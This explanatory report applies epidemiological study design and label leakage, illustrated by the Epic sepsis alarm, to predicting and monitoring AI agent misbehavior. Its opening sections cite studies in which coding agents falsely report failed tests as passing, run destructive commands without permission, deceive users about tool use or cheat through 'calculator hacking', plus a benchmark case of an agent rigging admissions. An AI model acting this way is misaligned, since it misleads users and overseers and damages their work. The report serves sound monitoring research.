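# Predicting AI misbehavior: retrospective incident data and prospective tests

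## Predictors, outcomes and the moment of onset

Predicting AI misbehavior means estimating, before any harm has happened, how likely an AI system is to deceive its user, cheat on a task, take an unauthorized action or do something else its makers would want to prevent. The systems are mostly large language models (the programs behind chatbots) and agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps by running commands, editing files and calling other software. A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and a transcript is the log of what the user and the agent wrote and did during the run.

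Researchers who want warning signs of AI misbehavior naturally start with the very large numbers of transcripts that AI companies hold and with public databases that collect reports of harm caused by AI systems. They gather the cases that went wrong and treat the features those cases share as signs of danger. But a feature found in most harmful cases may have appeared only after the harm started, in which case nobody could have used it as a warning. Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

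### Misbehavior, incidents and predictors

Misbehavior is conduct by an AI system that its developer or user did not want and that causes or risks harm. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 categories of it in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Some were forbidden content, such as sexual material, and others were actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and found that some agents said failed tests had passed and some ran destructive commands without permission. Developers lost only effort and trust in 90.5% of the 16,118 episodes of misbehavior it counted, while 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse.

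Their count is broader than misbehavior, since about 18% of the episodes involve code that simply had mistakes. An agent that honestly tries to fix a bug and doesn't succeed has failed but hasn't misbehaved. Much of the research on predicting agent "failure" concerns this kind of failure, so its numbers apply to misbehavior only by analogy.

An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Some definitions exclude near misses. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, for example, uses "AI incident" only for events that led to actual harm and "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm.

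A predictor is anything measured about a model, a task or a run that someone uses to estimate the chance of later misbehavior. It could be a score on a laboratory test, the type of task, or the number of commands that have failed so far.

### Model, task and run

People who ask whether misbehavior is predictable can mean different things. A developer about to release a new model wants to know whether it will misbehave more than the last one. Williams and colleagues studied this question, whose answer is a rate. One form of cheating, which they call calculator hacking, occurred about 35 times per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. Knowing that rate exactly in advance would have helped a developer assess the release, but not predict which conversations would involve cheating.

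Someone deciding what work to give an agent wants to know whether that kind of task tends to go wrong. They can often find out before the run begins, from the task description and earlier attempts at similar work. Someone watching an agent that is already working wants to know whether that particular run is likely to go wrong.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) study ordinary failure rather than misbehavior in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. They connect task difficulty and run-level failure to separate decisions. Knowing that a task is hard helps with allocating computing power. Deciding whether to interrupt a run requires evidence that distinguishes it from the same agent's other runs of the same task. When researchers pool runs from many tasks and report one score, a predictor that has only learned which tasks are hard can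 appear to recognize when runs are going bad.

### Onset and the moment of use

Onset is the point in a run or deployment at which the harmful conduct begins. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a set of test cases for programs that monitor agents, formalizes this by treating a run as a sequence of steps x₁, …, x_T and defining k† as the first step that contains an overtly unethical action. A monitor given only the steps up to some k < k† has to predict whether such an action will follow, while a monitor given the whole sequence judges after the fact. In one case about university admissions, the agent publishes criteria, revises the weights in a scoring rubric and discusses how applicants fit with faculty members. Each step looks ordinary, but together they set up the pre-selection of candidates with ties to particular professors.

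Onset can be hard to date in real runs. Agents can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, and the effects of an early bad decision may not show until many steps later. Suppose an agent deletes a backup against instructions at step 12, corrupts the original file at step 30, and the user notices at step 45. Onset is step 12, but an analyst who dates the harm from the user's discovery will mistake 33 steps of aftermath for advance warning. When the onset is in doubt, the earlier candidate step is usually the safer choice. Using it may exclude some real early signs, but it keeps traces of the harm out of the predictors.

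The moment of use is when someone needs the prediction in order to act on it, and the prediction may use only information available by then. For a release decision, this moment comes before the release. For a run in progress, it comes at a step when there is still something to prevent.

Measuring a predictor even a few weeks after the moment of use can change how well it predicts. Whittle, Royle and colleagues (2017), in *Prognosis research ideally should measure time-varying predictors at their intended moment*, studied two groups of 296 and 756 patients who had seen a family doctor about muscle or joint pain. During the visit, the doctor recorded the patient's current pain from 0 to 10. Patients later answered the same question in a mailed questionnaire, which they returned after a median of 17 days in one group and 21 in the other. The researchers used these ratings to predict which patients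 would still not have improved at six months. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, models with the questionnaire rating scored 0.69 and 0.72 in the two groups, while models with the doctor's rating scored 0.57 and 0.66.

This may be partly because the later rating recorded a recovery already under way. Among patients who went on to improve, average pain had already dropped by 1.1 points in the smaller group and 1.6 in the larger by the time they filled in the questionnaire. Among the rest, it had moved by only about 0.3. The way patients were asked also differed, so timing may not explain the whole gap. A doctor who has to make a decision during the visit has only the earlier, less predictive rating.

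Detecting harm means recognizing it after it has begun, while predicting harm means estimating whether it will occur. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), a guide for people who build hospital prediction models, warns that close to the event, strong features "rather detect than predict" it. In one of its examples, a model forecasts death when staff disconnect a ventilator, after the family has decided to withdraw care.

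Detection is useful because an alarm that goes off when the first file is deleted may save the others. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, 91.5% of the visible fixes came after the developer had objected. But it is a mistake to report how well a sign detects misbehavior as if that measured how well it predicts misbehavior.

### An invented example: the user protests

Suppose a company has logged 10,000 agent runs, of which 100 were harmful, and someone proposes treating a user's protest as a warning sign. An analyst searches the complete transcripts and finds a protest in 90 of the harmful runs and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. (These numbers are invented.)

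Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that an alarm flags. Here the alarm is a protest, which occurred in 90 of the 100 harmful runs, so its sensitivity is 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right. Of the 288 runs with a protest, 90 were harmful, or 31%. Only 1% of all runs were harmful (the base rate), so a run with a protest is about 31 times as likely to be harmful as a run picked at random.

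Now the analyst cuts every harmful transcript just before onset, cuts the harmless ones at matched points, and searches again.

| | Whole transcripts | Cut before onset |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs with a protest (of 100) | 90 | 2 |
| Harmless runs with a protest (of 9,900) | 198 | 99 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 2% |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 2% |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.505 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the most common single score in this field. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Computing it involves pairing every harmful run with every harmless run, so 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless runs give 990,000 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the harmful run has the higher score, 0 if it has the lower, and one half if they tie, as in the formula in *Comparison of Semiparametric,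 Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests*. The AUROC is the average over all pairs.

A yes-or-no sign produces many ties. In the whole transcripts, 90 × 9,702 = 873,180 pairs have a protest in the harmful run only, and 114,840 pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the score is (873,180 + 57,420) / 990,000 = 0.94. After the cut, nearly all pairs are ties and the score is 0.505, while guessing would score 0.5. Whittle and colleagues' pain scores are on the same scale.

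Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common harm is, but AUROC does not. If only 10 of the 10,000 runs had been harmful, a protest with the same 90% sensitivity and the same 2% rate among harmless runs would still have an AUROC of 0.94. But it would flag about 200 harmless runs along with 9 harmful ones, for a predictive value of 4%. *PreAct-Bench* includes a milder case, with 8 malicious requests in 100. If a detector correctly classifies 90% of the malicious requests and 90% of the benign ones, only 44% of the requests it flags are malicious. Since misbehavior is usually rare, a high AUROC alone is a poor guide to whether a detector would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

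Protests no longer appeared to predict harm because users were protesting at what the agent had already done. Of the 90 protests in harmful runs, 88 came after onset. Epidemiologists call this reverse causation, in which the outcome, or its early stages, produces the supposed predictor. The other 2 protests are little evidence that protests predict harm. Users protested in 1% of the harmless runs before the matched cut, so we would expect about 1 protest in 100 harmful runs even if protests were unrelated to later harm. The 90% figure is still a correct measure of how often users notice harm.

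In real data on protests, the protest also comes after the agent's behavior by definition. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates the users of coding agents from recorded sessions, defines pushback as a reaction against the agent's work or claims. Tang and colleagues count an episode only if the developer later corrected or objected to what the agent did. Testing "the user protests" as a predictor on their episodes would give a sensitivity of 100%, because the protest was used to label the episode. This is a form of label leakage, in which information about the outcome enters the predictors and inflates measured accuracy. The count also leaves out cases where developers quietly repaired the code themselves, which are the cases this predictor would miss.

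### Why harmless runs need a cut as well

A harmless run has no onset at which to cut it, but leaving it whole biases the comparison because any sign has more chances to appear in a longer record. In the invented example, whole harmless runs would show a protest 2% of the time, the same as the cut harmful ones, only because they were longer. If only harmful transcripts stop early, run length also reveals the outcome, and a predictor can score well just by counting steps.

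Research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has a standard way to choose where to end the record of a patient who never develops it. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) call it onset matching in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*. They pair each patient without sepsis with a randomly chosen patient who developed it, provided the first patient's stay was at least as long as the second patient's time to onset. They then end the first patient's record at that same hour after admission. Applied to agents, a harmless run of 60 steps might be cut at step 25 because the harmful run randomly paired with it went wrong at that step.

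They also measured performance without matching, which can make the AUROC too high or too low. When they scored each patient once, six hours before onset, matching lowered the AUROC by 0.14 on an American dataset. The unmatched figure was too high, most likely because they were comparing patients about to develop sepsis with patients about to go home, who are usually stable and therefore easy to distinguish. Agent runs can also end calmly, with a report of success and thanks from the user. When the researchers instead took each patient's highest score over the whole stay, matching raised the AUROC by 0.04 on the American data and 0.08 on data from Berlin, because longer stays had given the healthy patients more chances to reach a high score by luck.

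Even a matched cut depends on the time of onset, which nobody knows during a run. It is a good check on whether a sign precedes the harm, but to estimate how an alarm would perform in use, an analyst has to choose moments without reference to the outcome, such as every tenth step. *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction* (Sherman, Gurm and colleagues, 2018) compared the two approaches on intensive-care records. Models trained and tested at times counted back from the event looked misleadingly good. On test data that imitated real use, they reached an AUROC of 0.831 for death in hospital and 0.740 for low blood potassium, while models trained at times counted forward from admission reached 0.882 and 0.829. For agents, the choice of moment can almost entirely determine the result. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), an agent's stated confidence had an AUROC for plain task failure of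 0.560 halfway through the run and 0.933 at the end.

### Two senses of "retrospective"

The word "retrospective" doesn't identify the studies with this problem, because people use it in two senses. They call a study retrospective if it starts after the outcomes have happened and looks back through records, and they call a measurement retrospective if someone took it after the outcome. A retrospective study can therefore use measurements taken before the outcome. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* (Vandenbroucke, von Elm and colleagues, 2007) advises against simply calling a study "prospective" or "retrospective", because the terms are ill defined and have at least three competing usages. It asks researchers to state exactly how and when they collected the data.

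Retrospective data can still provide predictors that precede the outcome. The European food-safety guidance *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence* gives the example of biological samples in a biobank, which a laboratory can analyze after a person falls ill to measure what was in the body beforehand. Similarly, researchers can use a timestamped agent log to pick out the first twenty steps of a run from last year, and the task description and the agent's permissions were in place before the run began.

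A study that collects new data can still measure a predictor too late. One of the two patient groups in Whittle and colleagues' work came from a study that followed people forward in time, and so was prospective by most definitions, but its questionnaire measured pain after the consultation at which a doctor would have needed the rating. A company could make the same mistake by starting a new study and asking engineers, after each incident, whether the agent had seemed odd beforehand. The engineers would already know about the incident, and that could affect what they remember. The food-safety guidance describes the same risk with cancer patients, who may remember past exposures differently from healthy people even when the exposures had nothing to do with the disease.

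Even if every early sign came before the harm, an analyst who already knows which runs were harmful can try hundreds of signs and keep whichever fits best. Fixing the prediction before seeing the outcomes protects against this, and it is possible even when the outcomes already exist. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 in what they call an outcome-blinded prediction. They froze their forecasts before inspecting the measurements from real use, although the forecasts incorporated a change to their method made after the model's release.

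## What epidemiology teaches about cross-sectional, case-control and cohort studies

Epidemiologists usually can't experiment on what makes people ill, so they compare people as they find them. The standard study designs for this differ in whom researchers sample, when they measure the predictor and what they can calculate from the results. Someone who pulls a hundred harmful transcripts out of a log and looks for common features is using one of these designs, and it has the same weaknesses for AI misbehavior as for disease.

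### Correlates, risk factors and causes

Kraemer, Kazdin and Offord (1997) argued that loose use of terms such as "risk factor" and "cause" was misleading research and policy, and they proposed criteria for telling the terms apart. *How Do Risk Factors Work Together?*, a later paper from the same group, defines a correlate as a measure somehow associated with the outcome, and a risk factor as a correlate shown to precede the outcome. A risk factor is causal if changing it has been shown to change the outcome.

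These labels depend on the evidence so far. If nobody has established whether a sign comes before the harm, it is called a correlate for now, even if later evidence shows that it came first. The user protests in the earlier invented example were a strong correlate of harm, but there was no good evidence that they were a risk factor.

A useful predictor has to precede the outcome, but it doesn't have to cause it. *Tutorial*, a guide to predicting blood clots (Nemeth, Smeets and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of gray hair, which predicts death very well without causing it. The same seems to be true of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood, and coronary heart disease. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* reports that each standard deviation increase in measured C-reactive protein is associated with a 33% higher risk of the disease, but people whose genes give them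 higher levels have no extra risk (a risk ratio of 1.00). Measuring the protein can therefore help doctors identify people at risk, but lowering it probably wouldn't protect them, whereas lowering LDL cholesterol does.

Authors define the terms differently. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* reserves "risk factor" for causes, and Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about “risk factors”*, complain that researchers use the term for both prediction and explanation. The distinction matters for AI too. Suppose deployments with long system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model) misbehave more often, but only because companies write long prompts for difficult jobs. Prompt length would then help someone decide which deployments to watch, but shortening the prompts would not reduce misbehavior.

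Whether a sign comes first also depends on what counts as one case. *Failure to define low back pain as a disease or an episode*, a systematic review, concluded that this failure makes research on the causes of back pain unsuitable for its purpose. If a patient stops exercising between two bouts of pain, the change comes after the first bout but before the second. If an agent deletes files without permission on Monday and again on Friday, a complaint on Wednesday comes too late to warn of the first deletion but may be a fair predictor of the second. An analyst has to decide whether a case is one run or the whole deployment before asking what preceded it.

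### The designs, starting with case series

| Design | Whom researchers sample | When they measure the predictor | What they can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case series | Only people with the outcome | Usually afterwards | How common a sign is among cases |
| Cross-sectional | A population at one moment | At the same time as the outcome | Prevalence, and association with having the disease now |
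| Case-control | People with the outcome and a separate group without it | Usually afterwards, from memory or records | Odds ratio |
| Nested case-control | Cases and some non-cases from one fully counted cohort | Often from material stored before the outcome | Odds ratio and absolute risk |
| Case-cohort | All cases, plus a random sample of the whole cohort | Often from material stored before the outcome | Relative and absolute risk |
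| Retrospective cohort | Everyone in old records who was free of the outcome at a start date | Before the outcome, when someone made the record | Absolute risk |
| Prospective cohort | People who are free of the outcome now | Now, before the outcome | Absolute risk |

A case series gives the sensitivity of a sign but not its false alarm rate. If failed commands appear in 95 of 100 harmful runs but also in 95 of 100 harmless ones, they are no use as a warning sign.

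A study doesn't need a comparison group when the harm almost never happens without the exposure. MAGICapp's *How to rate Risk of bias in Observational studies* generally treats case series as very low-quality evidence, but it accepts them for judging how often a colonoscopy perforates the bowel. People who don't have a colonoscopy almost never suffer this injury, so a large, representative series of patients who had the procedure is enough. That series includes the patients who weren't harmed, so it has a denominator, the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred. The AI equivalent would be a list of every run in which an agent had permission to delete a company's live data, because a list of the deletions alone wouldn't give a rate.

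### Cross-sectional studies: reverse causation and survivor bias

In a cross-sectional study, researchers examine a group of people once and record both the predictor and the disease. Kraemer (2009) points out in *Epidemiological Methods* that a factor that correlates with the disease in such a study may be a symptom or a result of it. The same reverse causation made protests look like a warning sign.

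*Identification of cognitive impairment in patients with hypertension* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies that built models of which people with high blood pressure have, or will develop, trouble with memory and thinking. Sixteen of the studies were cross-sectional, so the impairment may already have existed when the researchers measured the predictors. Depression was a common predictor, but people may become depressed because their memory is failing. Age and education were also common, and they are much less open to this problem because impairment doesn't change a person's age or earlier schooling. Most of the models that combined several predictors had an AUROC above 0.70. In the cross-sectional studies, that figure measures how well a model identifies people who are already impaired, and it may be a poor guide to how well the model would predict who will become impaired.

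An analyst can easily do a cross-sectional study of transcripts without noticing. This happens when the analyst checks each finished run for harm and for, say, an apology from the agent, but does not record which came first.

Cross-sectional studies also miss people who have died or recovered by the day of the survey. Epidemiologists distinguish incidence, the new cases over a period, from prevalence, the cases at one moment. Kraemer warns that when people recover from a disease or leave the population because of it, a correlate of prevalence may reflect treatment, or how the disease comes and goes, as much as the risk of getting it.

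Survivor bias arises when the missing people are those the disease killed, and it can even reverse the direction of an association. In an invented example, 100 people a year contract a disease. Fifty carry a certain gene variant and die after a month, and the other fifty live for ten years. A survey on any given day would find about 4 living patients with the variant and 500 without it, so fewer than 1% would be carriers. If 10% of healthy people carry the variant, it would look protective, although carriers are nine times as likely to fall ill. A survey of the AI systems now in use can have the same bias if companies have already withdrawn the ones that did the most damage.

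### Case-control studies: recall bias and spectrum bias

A survey finds few cases of a rare outcome, so researchers doing a case-control study start from the outcome. They select people who have the disease (cases) and people who don't (controls), then look back for differences between the two groups. Nemeth and colleagues consider the large number of cases an important strength because it lets researchers examine many possible predictors at once.

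They recommend the design mainly for finding candidate predictors, and that is how researchers have used it. Bouwmeester, Zuithoff and colleagues (2012), in *Reporting and Methods in Clinical Prediction Research*, examined 71 prediction studies published in six leading medical journals in 2008. Six of the studies used a case-control design, all to search for predictors rather than to build or test a complete prediction model.

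Retrospective studies that rely on memory have recall bias. Cancer patients, for example, remember past exposures differently from healthy people. Nemeth and colleagues warn of this bias in patient questionnaires. Timestamped logs avoid much of it because their entries don't change after an incident. But someone who knows the outcome when reading a log may still find an ordinary step suspicious.

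Spectrum bias arises when researchers compare obvious cases with clearly healthy controls. A blood test for ovarian cancer might look excellent if researchers tried it on women with advanced tumors and on healthy volunteers. It may do much worse on the patients doctors need it for, women with symptoms, some of whom have early cancer and some harmless cysts. The usual protection is to enroll every eligible patient in order of arrival. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies* (Moons, de Groot and colleagues, 2014) cites a review of 83 models for detecting ovarian cancer. The studies in that review often hadn't done this, which left room for selective sampling.

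Do and colleagues saw AUROC drop by 0.14 with onset matching, which gives an idea of how large such an effect can be. In AI logs, the corresponding mistake would be to compare a few spectacular failures with short, routine jobs that had little chance of going wrong.

### What an odds ratio leaves out

Even a case-control study with careful timing and well-chosen controls doesn't give the probability of harm. Suppose an analyst takes 100 harmful runs and 100 harmless ones and checks whether the agent opened a file outside its assigned folder, counting only what happened before onset or a matched cut. The sign appears in 60 of the harmful runs and 30 of the harmless ones. (These numbers are invented too.)

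The odds of the sign are 60 to 40, or 1.5, among the harmful runs and 30 to 70, or 0.43, among the harmless ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.5. The share of runs with the sign that were harmful, 60 of 90 or 67%, depends on the analyst's decision to take equal numbers of harmful and harmless runs. With 900 harmless runs instead of 100, about 270 of them would show the sign, and the share would be 60 of 330, or 18%.

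Now suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the company's runs is harmful, and consider a million runs.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the sign | 600 | 299,700 | 300,300 | 0.20% |
| Without the sign | 400 | 699,300 | 699,700 | 0.06% |
| All runs | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.10% |

The real positive predictive value is 0.2%, or one harmful run for every 500 alarms. The odds ratio is still 3.5, because sampling more or fewer harmless runs multiplies both harmless counts by the same number, which cancels out. Researchers can therefore estimate an odds ratio without knowing how common the outcome is, but for the same reason they can't calculate the probability of harm from the odds ratio alone.

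The sign is somewhat informative, since runs that show it are about 3.5 times as likely to be harmful as runs that don't. For rare outcomes, the odds ratio is always close to this ratio of risks. But Kraemer argues that no odds ratio, however large, guarantees that a factor matters in practice, and prefers measures such as the "number needed to take". This is the number of people with the factor one would have to follow to find one more case than among as many people without it. It equals 1 divided by the difference between the two groups' risks.

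In the example, the risks differ by about 0.14 percentage points, so the number is about 700. If harm were common, with a risk of 65% when the sign is present and 35% when it is absent, the odds ratio would be almost the same, but the number would be about 3.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what people do in response to an alarm. Kraemer would question costly and risky surgery on 500 patients to prevent one case of heart disease, but might well give 500 patients half a baby aspirin a day for the same benefit. Similarly, stopping 500 agent runs to catch one harmful run would often not be worthwhile, but having a second program read those runs might be.

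### Sampling from a cohort that someone has counted

Researchers can supply the base rate that the case-control analyst lacked by drawing their cases and controls from a cohort whose members they have already counted. This is called a nested case-control study. Because they know what share of each group they sampled, they can weight the results to match the cohort. If the 100 harmful and 100 harmless runs were drawn at random from those in the million above, each sampled harmful run would have a weight of 10 and each harmless run a weight of 9,990. The weighted counts of runs with the sign would be 600 harmful and 299,700 harmless, which gives the correct result that 0.2% of runs with the sign are harmful.

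In a case-cohort study, researchers draw a random sample from the whole cohort, regardless of who falls ill, and add all the cases. They can use the same sample as the comparison group for several diseases. Someone studying AI agents could likewise compare one random sample of runs both with runs that involved deception and with runs that involved deleted data.

Both designs save money when the predictor is expensive to measure. A laboratory with thousands of frozen blood samples only has to analyze the samples of the people selected. A company can count a million runs automatically and pay people to read a few hundred. The readers still need transcripts that stop before the misbehavior begins or, for runs without misbehavior, at a matched point.

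### Retrospective and prospective cohorts

In a cohort study, researchers start with people who don't yet have the outcome, measure the predictors and see who develops it. They can do this with old records if the records have reliable dates. For a retrospective cohort of agent runs, an analyst might measure predictors in the first twenty steps of every run that began in March of last year. Because the sample includes the harmless runs too, the analyst can calculate absolute risks.

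Moons and colleagues note that retrospective cohorts usually allow longer follow-up, but their data are poorer and lack predictors that nobody thought to measure. Agent logs can have the same limits. If a company didn't record which files an agent could see, nobody can add that information a year later.

Moons and colleagues prefer prospective cohorts because researchers can plan how to measure both predictors and outcomes. The person measuring the predictor also can't know the outcome, because it hasn't happened yet. Bouwmeester and colleagues checked 68 studies for this and found that 51 measured the predictors without knowledge of the outcome, 44 of them because they were prospective.

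Only 12 studies reported the reverse precaution, in which the person judging the outcome doesn't know the predictors. For 11 others it wasn't needed, because the outcome was death from any cause. A prospective design doesn't ensure this blinding. A grader who sees an agent open a forbidden file early in a run may be quicker to call the ending harmful, which would make the early sign seem more predictive than it is. In medicine, expert panels often make a diagnosis using everything known about the patient, including the result of the test under study. Epidemiologists call the resulting error incorporation bias, a form of label leakage.

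Prospective studies also lose participants. In the larger of the two groups that Whittle and colleagues studied, 2,042 patients received a questionnaire, but only 756 (37%) had all the data needed for the analysis. Kraemer explains that standard methods can handle such losses if they are unrelated to the outcome. With AI agents, the losses often would be related to the outcome. If operators stop the runs that look suspicious, the runs with unknown endings are the ones most likely to have ended badly. Treatment causes a related problem in medicine. When doctors give blood thinners to the patients at highest risk of a clot, fewer of those patients develop clots, so the signs of high risk look like weaker predictors than they are.

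The length of follow-up can matter just as much. Kraemer describes a hypothetical factor associated with early onset of a disorder. Of the people with the factor, 30% eventually develop the disorder, most of them early, while 50% of the people without the factor develop it later. The factor would look like a risk factor in a short study but protective in a long one. Similarly, a sign that an agent is about to rush into a mistake might appear dangerous if researchers watched only the first 20 steps, but reassuring if they watched all 200.

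### What the guidance on prediction studies requires

Medical researchers have turned many of these lessons into checklists for models that predict disease. The checklists apply to AI misbehavior only by analogy, but the reasoning carries over well.

CHARMS, the checklist that Moons and colleagues published in 2014, recommends cohort, nested case-control or case-cohort data for prognosis (predicting what will happen) and cross-sectional data for diagnosis (detecting what is already the case). It calls an ordinary case-control study inappropriate for developing a prediction model, because the model's estimates of absolute risk will be wrong.

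CHARMS also excludes predictors that become available only after the moment of use. A model that includes measurements taken during a hip operation can't help surgeons predict beforehand who will be in pain afterwards. Likewise, the number of commands that fail during a run can't help anyone decide whether to start it. Whittle and colleagues quote a similar rule from TRIPOD, a checklist for reporting prediction studies. Under this rule, researchers should measure every predictor at or before the study's starting point, and its value should be known at the moment of use.

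*PROBAST* (2019) is a tool for judging whether a study's design or analysis has distorted its results. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates it to cover models built with machine learning. Reviewers using it ask, among other things, whether the predictors would be available when people use the model, whether anyone who measured them knew the outcome, and whether information leaked from the training data into the test data. An unfavorable answer is a warning, and the reviewer still has to judge how much it matters.

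Published studies often don't report enough to answer these questions. *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning* applied PROBAST to 152 cancer models. For 61 of them (40%), the reviewers couldn't tell whether the predictors would have been available in time. For 78 (51%), they couldn't tell whether the people who measured the predictors already knew the outcome. These models may have been fine, but readers can't check.

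### When cross-sectional data are enough

Cross-sectional data is still useful for detecting a problem that already exists. A doctor making a diagnosis wants to know whether a disease is present now, and a symptom that the disease causes is excellent evidence of that. Similarly, the designers of a monitor that detects harm already under way can use user protests as evidence, even though the harm causes them.

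Cross-sectional data can also support prediction when the predictor can't have changed since before the outcome. Nemeth and colleagues give the example of gene variants that raise the risk of blood clots. A researcher can test for them after the clot because the patient was born with them. Kraemer calls such traits fixed markers and includes year of birth among them. Fixed markers always precede the outcome, but the other biases remain. The invented gene variant that killed its carriers within a month was a fixed marker, yet its effect still appeared reversed in a survey.

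The model version, the system prompt and the tools an agent may use are normally fixed before a run starts, so nothing that goes wrong later can affect their initial values. The number of failed commands, the agent's stated confidence, the user's tone and the contents of the files change during the run, so an analyst who uses any of these has to record when it was measured.

Even properties that seem fixed need to be recorded at the start, because a provider may update a model without changing its name, and a user may grant a new tool partway through. Records that contain only the current settings can also reintroduce reverse causation. Suppose a company removes the ability to run commands from every agent that has caused an incident. A later survey of its settings would show that harmful agents tend to lack this ability, and an analyst might conclude that granting it is safe.

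Fixed properties also can't distinguish between runs that share them, but unlike genes, they can be changed between runs. Kraemer points out that fixed markers are of little use for designing preventive treatment, because nobody can change them. A company can rewrite a system prompt or withdraw a tool to test directly whether either is a causal risk factor.

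## A medical example: the Epic sepsis alarm

In one documented case of label leakage, a hospital alarm for sepsis relied partly on signs that doctors had already recognized the disease. Hundreds of hospitals have used the alarm, which Epic Systems built into its medical records software. That software serves 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

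Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early symptoms are vague and no single test confirms the disease, so doctors miss some cases and catch others late.

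The first version of the alarm uses a formula that combines a patient's age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures into a risk score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes, and the alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and each hospital chose its own.

### How orders give away a doctor's suspicion

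A doctor who suspects sepsis usually orders a blood culture, which checks for bacteria in the patient's blood, and a lactate test, because lactate can build up when tissues are short of oxygen. Antibiotics often follow quickly. Few patients get this combination unless someone already suspects a serious infection. A program that can see the orders can therefore identify many patients with sepsis without using their temperature or blood pressure.

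*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) calls this label leakage. The doctor's suspicion is an expert's opinion about the outcome, so a model that copies it will look accurate. But the copy is of little use to the doctor, who already holds that opinion.

The way Epic developed the first version may have encouraged this. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the alarm, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model therefore learned to match doctors' judgments of who had sepsis and when, although doctors sometimes miss cases.

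Agent logs can contain similar giveaways, such as an operator withdrawing a permission after noticing something worrying.

### Alarms that came late

Lead time is the time from an alarm to the event it warns about, and it is negative if the alarm comes after the event. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) studied the Epic alarm at five hospitals in Colorado in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*. The alarm had an AUROC of 0.73, better than the 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. But Epic's score typically reached the threshold 7 hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test. The software didn't run in the emergency departments, which may explain part of the delay.

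Two years later, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The alarm could have given doctors new information in only 183 (7%) of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, because in the rest it did not flag the patient or doctors gave antibiotics in time.

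*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. The alarm went off in 7,183 visits, and 2,253 of those patients had sepsis at some point during their stay, for a positive predictive value of 31%. But in half of the 2,253 cases, the alarm came after sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was 0 minutes. When the researchers counted only sepsis that began within six hours after the alarm, the positive predictive value fell to 7.6%.

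### Removing the scores that came after treatment

Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the alarm's accuracy came from scores calculated after doctors had acted. They examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. Epic's software had calculated the scores during ordinary care. The researchers took each patient's highest score before a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier. The sensitivity and predictive value figures use the hospital's alarm threshold of 6.

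| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A "sign of treatment" was an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The median order for antibiotics came 55 minutes before that point. American hospitals have a reason to act early because a national quality measure rewards prompt treatment.

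Before any sign of treatment, the alarm was no better than chance. It flagged a fifth of the hospital's patients, and only 5% of those developed sepsis, about the same as the rate among all patients.

The AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers used only scores from before the first blood culture, and 0.61 when they used only scores from before the first order for fluids. A culture order may be a strong sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. Fewer than a third of the sepsis patients had an order for fluids, usually at about the time they met the sepsis criteria.

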